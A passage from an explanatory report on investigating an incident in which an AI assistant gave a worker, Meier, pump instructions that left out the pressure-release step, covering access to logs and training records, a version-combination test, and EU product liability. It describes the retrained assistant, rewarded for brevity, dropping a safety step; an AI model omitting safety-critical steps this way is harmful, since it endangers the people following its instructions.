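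| Training changes | Whether ratings rewarded shorter answers | Vendor or developer | Audit clause or a court order |
| Release tests and other customers' complaints | Whether the vendor had a warning | Vendor | Court order, probably with confidentiality terms |
| Pump readings | Whether the pump was under pressure | Manufacturer or its sensor supplier | Its own files, or the Data Act |

Meier can also use the GDPR's right of access to ask for his own exchanges with the assistant, but not for the model or its training records. If the assistant counted as high-risk, a regulator could demand the logs and documentation from the vendor, but the manufacturer couldn't use the regulator's powers.

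With a good contract, the manufacturer can therefore learn what the assistant told Meier, but it may need a court to learn why. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that organisations often find after a failure that their formally compliant records can't explain it. By its analysis, a system of fixed rules can fill in every field of a decision record, while ordinary machine learning can fill in very few. It also finds that agents scatter the evidence and make responsibility unclear. The paper compares these systems only in theory and doesn't measure real investigations, but its conclusion fits the table above, in which up to six companies could hold some of the evidence.

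The April 2025 update also suggests that the investigator should use the records to test combinations of changes, because OpenAI's changes had looked harmless one at a time. The shared model, the handbook and the system prompt each have an old and a new version, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the investigator asks Meier's question 100 times with each, and the assistant leaves out the pressure step twice with everything old, five times with only the new model, four times with only the new handbook, and 60 times with both, whichever prompt it uses. The likely explanation is that the new handbook describes releasing pressure in a separate chapter, and the retrained model, which was rewarded for brevity, no longer adds the step itself.

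In that case, both companies contributed. The manufacturer, as Meier's employer, has to give him safe instructions and can't escape that duty by blaming its software. The vendor may be liable to him under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Meier would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the vendor was careless. If the defect came from an update under the vendor's control, the vendor couldn't defend itself by showing that the assistant was safe when first sold. If both companies are liable for the same injury, Meier can generally claim the full amount from either.

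The directive also helps Meier get evidence. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. But a vendor that had already deleted the logs on its normal schedule could answer that it has nothing to disclose. Meier generally has three years to sue, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

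The manufacturer can't use the directive to recover its own losses, so it has to rely on its contract, which caps liability and may include an arbitration clause limiting the evidence it can demand. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, the exchange with Meier will be gone by 5 June. The manufacturer should write to the vendor on 7 May, identify the exchange, and ask it to suspend deletion and save the model version, adapter, search index and training records. It should send the same request to the cloud company and the developer, because a company outside the dispute may have no duty to preserve records until a contract or court requires it.
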